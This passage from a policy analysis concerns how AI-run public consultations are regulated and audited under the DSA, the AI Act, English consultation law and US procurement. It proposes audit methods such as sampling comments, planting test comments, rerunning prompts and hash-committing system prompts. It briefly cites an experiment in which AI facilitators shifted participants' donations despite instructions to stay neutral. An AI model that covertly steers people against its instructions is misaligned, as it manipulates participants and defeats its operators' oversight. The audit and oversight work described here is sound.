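On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) for the largest services, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's deadline as the end of November, but under the Act the duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, which would be around the end of December. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026)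 explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Landemore's proposed global consultation would take place in ordinary chats, so it is unclear whether the rules would cover it.

Enforcement is slow even where the duties clearly apply. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers who wanted data. X and Musk have appealed (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de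 transparência*, 2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait for the data until January 2027, more than three years after the proceedings began.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It classes influencing how people vote in an election or referendum as a high-risk use, unless the public is never directly exposed to the system's output. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A careful convener would want the developer of any deliberation tool to do all of this.

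Few such tools will qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. Software that recommends a party to voters based on their opinions is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that a political actor uses to argue for a policy. A system that a research agency uses to collect and analyse information is not, provided it is objective, transparent and intended only to inform. Most consultation summaries would presumably fall into that category.

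The Commission's draft guidelines, which it expects to finalise by the end of 2026, make intention decisive. According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a system has to be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". This test is workable for political advertising but poorly suited to AI facilitators, since those in DeepMind's charity experiment shifted money despite instructions to stay neutral.

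Suppose a government uses an AI to facilitate discussions before a referendum. The AI is high-risk if the government wants a particular result, but probably not if the government only wants voters to understand the question, even if the AI favours one side by accident. To show that the AI is high-risk, a regulator would have to prove the government's intention, perhaps from a prompt that looks harmless. EPD welcomes the draft as broader than it had expected but wants the Commission to explain more clearly when a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk.

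### What the AI Act requires operators to disclose

Article 50 of the Act applies more widely. Developers must design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Organisations must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm William Fry points out that open-source platforms are not exempt.

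The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and the exemption lapses if an AI substantially rewrites the text after the review. A civil servant who reads a five-page summary without looking at any of the comments it summarizes probably hasn't done enough to leave off the label.

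No court has yet had much chance to interpret these rules, but their likely effect on deliberation tools is as follows:

| Tool | High-risk? | What people should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that matches voters with parties | Yes | That it is an AI |
| AI facilitator in a discussion of local clinics | No | That it is an AI |
| AI facilitator in discussions before a referendum | Only if its purpose is to sway votes | That it is an AI |
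| AI summary on a government website | No | That AI wrote it, unless a person reviewed the substance |
| AI summary that only officials read | No | Nothing |

The last row is the most troubling, because a summary is used mostly inside the ministry. The guidelines treat an organisation's internal documents as unpublished, so Article 50 does not require a label on them. The article also gives participants no right to see the system prompt, so they may know that an AI ran their discussion without knowing what the operator told it to do.

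The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, and label AI text on public matters | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on sale before August | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses such as influencing votes | 2 December 2027 |
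| Bring older high-risk systems used by public authorities into line | 2 August 2030 |

*EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the date for marking. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for high-risk uses, which the amendments postponed. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the 2030 date. Even the duties now in force may go unenforced in some places, because several member states have not yet appointed the necessary authorities, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

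### English consultation law and American procurement

English law places a duty on the convener, whether or not it uses AI. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, a judge accepted four rules for public consultations. The authority has to consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond sensibly, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. An authority that chooses to consult has to follow these rules even if no statute required it to consult.

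The rules can cover how a convener frames a question, which the EU's AI rules do not. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey, another London borough, because the council had consulted residents on a cut to council tax support without telling them about the alternatives it had rejected. A court that followed this reasoning might object to an AI-run consultation that offered people a misleading choice, even if the software summarised their answers accurately.

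English courts let ministers meet the duty of conscientious consideration by relying on officials' summaries instead of reading every response, provided the summaries leave out nothing that the minister is legally bound to consider. A model could write such a summary. If it left out an important objection, the decision might be unlawful, but somebody would have to discover the omission and normally go to court within three months. The court would also usually have to refuse a remedy if it was highly likely that the decision would have been much the same without the omission. The duty therefore best protects well-organised objectors who kept copies of their submissions.

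Governments can also use their buying power to control vendors and model developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels for non-compliance.

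The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. Participants in a public deliberation would benefit from the same disclosures, and the order shows that a large customer can ask for them. But the government is also using procurement to press its own definition of neutrality on developers. The order covers only federal purchases, yet a developer that adjusts its main model to win them may sell the same model to states and cities. A city's summary of comments about racial discrimination could then change even though the city hadn't asked for anything different.

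Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about influence in the other direction, by developers over elected governments. Their remedies include keeping records of decisions and buying from a wider range of suppliers. A wider range would help against pressure from either side, unless the suppliers all had to please the same large customer.

### Certification and audit rights

Weinberg says almost no standards govern AI for public deliberation, although international norms exist for monitoring election technology. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD, the International Organization for Standardization or the Partnership on AI should set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, minority views and control of data. Public bodies would then use only tools that met these requirements.

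Certification would mainly restrain vendors. It would also cost them money, which a nonprofit like the Computational Democracy Project could afford less easily than a large software company. A badly designed scheme might therefore leave governments with fewer suppliers. It could also certify a version that is no longer the one in use, because the vendor updates the model and the operator writes a new prompt after the test. Polis, for example, could have passed a test in February 2025 and acquired its routing bug in March.

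It is also unclear what the test should be. Reber (2025) observes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary that reflects every side of a political debate. Reber is a research director of the Democratic Commons, a French-led project with more than 30 researchers that evaluates language models against five democratic principles. Practitioners from Make.org, which develops civic platforms, helped identify the uses it studies. They bring experience that academics lack, but a certification body that relied on such help would need rules to keep vendors from designing the tests for their own products.

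A contract can give a public body the right to audit what a certificate doesn't cover, including the prompt and any later changes. Weinberg wants public bodies to employ people who can carry out a real audit, and to make passing one a condition of renewal. He acknowledges that public-sector pay makes such people hard to recruit. Smaller councils could share a team, since few of them run enough consultations to keep an auditor busy.

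An audit puts pressure on a vendor only if the convener can leave, and lock-in can make leaving very expensive. A city might have years of votes in the vendor's format, staff who know only its software, and thousands of residents with accounts on its platform. If the vendor then raised its prices, changed its ranking rule or closed the service, the city would have little choice but to accept. Before signing, the city should therefore secure the right to export its data in a usable format, and it should test the export while the contract is running. The contract should also require notice of any model change and let the city withhold payment.

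These contracts give the rights to the convener, so they help a government control its vendor but do nothing to stop a government that wants a slanted summary. To prevent that, the contract would have to give the same access to someone outside the government, such as a parliamentary committee, a public audit office or a panel of participants.

### Community Notes: open code and data, one owner

Weinberg also wants governments and foundations to fund open-source, democratically governed platforms, so that public deliberation does not depend on a company's commercial decisions. X's Community Notes is a large-scale precedent for open code, though not for public ownership.

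Volunteers on X propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The software shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful. It does this by estimating five quantities from the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

In the basic version, a note needs a helpfulness score of about 0.40 to appear. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the average and generosity together come to 0.2.

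| | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful overall | Slant | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A has more supporters, but the formula attributes much of its support to its slant, so only B passes. The real software also pulls scores towards zero when there is little evidence for them. Unlike Polis, this method does not divide people into fixed groups, so a note's score cannot jump because the software has redrawn a boundary. But the basic version places everyone on a single line of opinion, and a minority that disagrees with both ends of that line gets little protection.

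X publishes the code for Community Notes together with the notes and ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and check which notes should have appeared. This is much more useful than code alone. When Twitter published part of the code for its main feed in 2023, it left out the data and trained models that outsiders needed to reproduce anyone's feed.

The owner still controls Community Notes, despite its openness. In February 2025, during an argument about the popularity of Ukraine's president, Musk said that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix it. X can change the threshold, remove contributors or end the programme without asking the people who write the notes. Researchers could probably detect a change to the formula, but they could not reverse it. X can also stop publishing the data, and regulators have fined it for obstructing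 researchers elsewhere on the platform.

A public body could own a deliberation platform instead. That would restrain private vendors and prevent a sudden commercial closure, but taxpayers would have to fund maintenance every year, even when the government had no interest in consulting the public. The convener would also run the tool, as with Britain's Consult, which is a weakness, unless the owner was independent of ministers, as some electoral commissions are.

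### Data control and participant checks

Weinberg argues that what people write in a deliberation is democratic speech, and that law rather than a vendor's terms of service should govern it. He wants the data to stay within the jurisdiction that held the deliberation, under independent oversight. Companies could reuse it commercially only with explicit democratic authorisation. Without that, a vendor or model developer could not, for example, train its next product on the comments. Local storage may cost more, and it could rule out a better model that runs only on servers abroad.

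It could also put participants at risk from their own government. In Weinberg's healthcare story, a comment about undocumented neighbours who avoid a clinic could interest immigration officials. Keeping that comment on a state server would protect the writer from a foreign company, but perhaps not from those officials. Removing her name would not help much if she had mentioned her street. Conveners should therefore collect as little identifying information as they can, and let an auditor read sensitive comments in confidence when publishing them would be unsafe.

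Letting participants check the summary before the convener receives it would show them what the software did with their words, which the data rules would not do. They would learn more if operators also explained how they had weighted each contribution, as Weinberg proposes. The check would restrain the operator and expose errors that only the writer of a contribution could recognise. It would also lengthen the process, because somebody has to read the complaints and correct the summary.

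A participant check can work even if few people take part. On the Habermolt site, 8 of 91 users revised an opinion that their agent had written. If people checked a summary at the same rate, about 18 of the 200 commenters in Weinberg's transport example would complain that the report had left out their neighbourhood. That should be enough to alert an organiser who groups complaints by subject, though one who answers them individually may miss the pattern. The rate could be much lower among people who struggle with the report's language, whose comments are also among the most likely to be left out.

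Beth Simone Noveck, who works on AI in government, sets out broader standards in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026). AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace its claims to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest them. What a government hears should also connect clearly to its decisions.

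An organiser would have to turn these goals into tests. For traceability, an auditor could pick 50 sentences from a summary and count how many the comments support. For disagreement, the auditor could list the main disputes in a sample of comments and count how many the summary describes. Both tests are needed because a bland summary might pass the first easily by claiming very little.

Most of Noveck's standards restrain the people who operate and supply the software. Her demand for a connection to decisions applies to the convener, but officials can easily meet it without changing any decision. They can list measures they had already planned next to the public's priorities, as some did in Los Angeles. Officials would be more convincing if they said which decision changed and explained why they rejected any popular proposals.

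Noveck and her colleagues have also developed a course that teaches public servants how to consult people using AI. She argues that the cost of processing comments is falling quickly, and that the harder problem for officials now is knowing whom to involve and how to use the answers. Training is probably cheaper than building a platform, but a trained official can still ignore what people said.

### Finding what a summary left out

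Transparency would make most of these proposals easier to enforce, but someone would still have to test what the systems do. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could undermine deliberation even if it were completely open about how it works.

In Weinberg's transport example, 200 of 10,000 comments concern one immigrant neighbourhood. An auditor who reads *n* comments at random misses all 200 with probability of about 0.98ⁿ. For 150 comments, this probability is 0.048, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one comment about the neighbourhood. Reading 150 comments at two minutes each would take five hours.

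Finding one comment may not be enough, because the auditor could take it for an isolated complaint. A sample of 150 will contain three on average, but the chance of it containing at least three is only 58 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least five, the auditor would need to read about 450. It would be quicker to read 150, write down every concern missing from the summary, and then search all 10,000 comments for more that raise the same concerns.

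Random checks work badly for very rare concerns. If only 20 of the 10,000 comments raise a problem, a random sample of 150 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would need to read nearly 1,400 to reach 95 per cent. An auditor who knows where a summary is likely to fail can read fewer comments. Suppose 2,000 comments are in languages other than English, and all 200 comments about the neighbourhood are among them. Reading 30 of those 2,000 at random gives the auditor about the same chance of finding the concern as reading 150 from the whole collection.

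The auditor can also plant comments in a private copy of the data. If the software's summary of this copy omits a concern that the auditor invented and inserted 200 times, that is clear evidence of a weakness. This tests whether the system can keep a rare concern, while reading the real comments shows whether it lost any this time. The invented comments should vary in length, tone and spelling, because a system may handle tidy paragraphs better than real complaints.

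### Rerunning the summary

Once a concern has gone missing, the auditor can try to find out why by giving the same comments to another model, and by changing the operator's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide the pattern, since they removed the instructions in Grok's prompt one at a time. A model can write a different summary each time, so one rerun proves little. The auditor might produce ten with each combination and ask readers, who do not know which is which, whether the neighbourhood appears. The results could look like this:

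| Summaries that mention the neighbourhood | Operator's instructions | Same instructions without the limit of four themes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Another developer's model | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In this invented case, the limit on themes is the cause. If it made no difference, a gap between 1 and 8 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries. If both figures had been low for the original model and high for the other, the auditor would suspect the original model. If all four had been low, the cause might be another instruction or a weakness that both models share, and the auditor would have to keep looking.

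The computing should take little effort compared with reading 40 summaries. Getting the materials for the audit is harder. They include every comment, the exact prompt, the settings and the model version. Developers retire old models, so an auditor may be unable to repeat the original run two years later. The comments need to include those that moderators deleted, because a rerun that uses only approved comments will repeat any bias in the approvals.

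A rerun can show that an instruction caused the omission, but to establish capture, the auditor would also need emails or witnesses that reveal why the operator wrote the instruction.

### Testing a live facilitator

An auditor cannot rerun a conversation with the same people, because they remember what happened the first time, so testing a live facilitator takes a randomised experiment. For a yes-or-no vote, the number of people in each arm of the experiment is roughly

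*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares voting yes with and without the facilitator. The 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the facilitator moves an evenly split vote by 5.5 points, from 50 to 55.5 per cent, the formula gives about 1,300 people in each arm.

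That assumes that people vote independently, and people who have just deliberated together do not. For groups of *m* people, the auditor has to multiply the number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how alike the votes within a group are. With groups of ten, the cost rises quickly:

| Similarity within groups (*r*) | People in each arm | Groups in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,290 | 129 |
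| 0.05 | 1,870 | 187 |
| 0.1 | 2,450 | 245 |
| 0.3 | 4,770 | 477 |

If *r* is 0.1 and each participant receives £20, payments alone cost about £98,000 across the two arms. (The earlier estimate of 52 groups per condition was for budget shares, which vary much less than yes-or-no votes.) Recording each person's opinion beforehand makes the test cheaper. If votes before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the auditor needs only about half as many participants.

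Testing more questions makes the audit even more expensive. With 20 independent questions and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, a perfectly neutral facilitator has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A stricter standard for each question solves this but nearly doubles the number of people needed. No town council could justify that expense for a single meeting, but a vendor that sells the same facilitator to hundreds of councils could. The councils could also share the cost of one test, provided they all used the version and instructions that the auditor had tested.

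### Who appoints the auditor

The DSA makes very large platforms pay for their own audits. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the law requires independence. A convener could set aside money for the audit at the start and let a public audit office choose the auditor. If the subject is bitterly contested, representatives of the opposing sides could choose the auditor together.

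The operator may reasonably want to keep its prompt private during the consultation, so that organised groups cannot write comments designed to exploit it. It can still commit to the prompt by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When the consultation closes, the operator gives the prompt to the auditor, who checks that it produces the same code. This takes almost no effort and stops the operator from substituting a more innocent prompt afterwards. It does not prove that the software used that prompt, so the auditor should also rerun some of the logged comments and check that the results resemble the originals.
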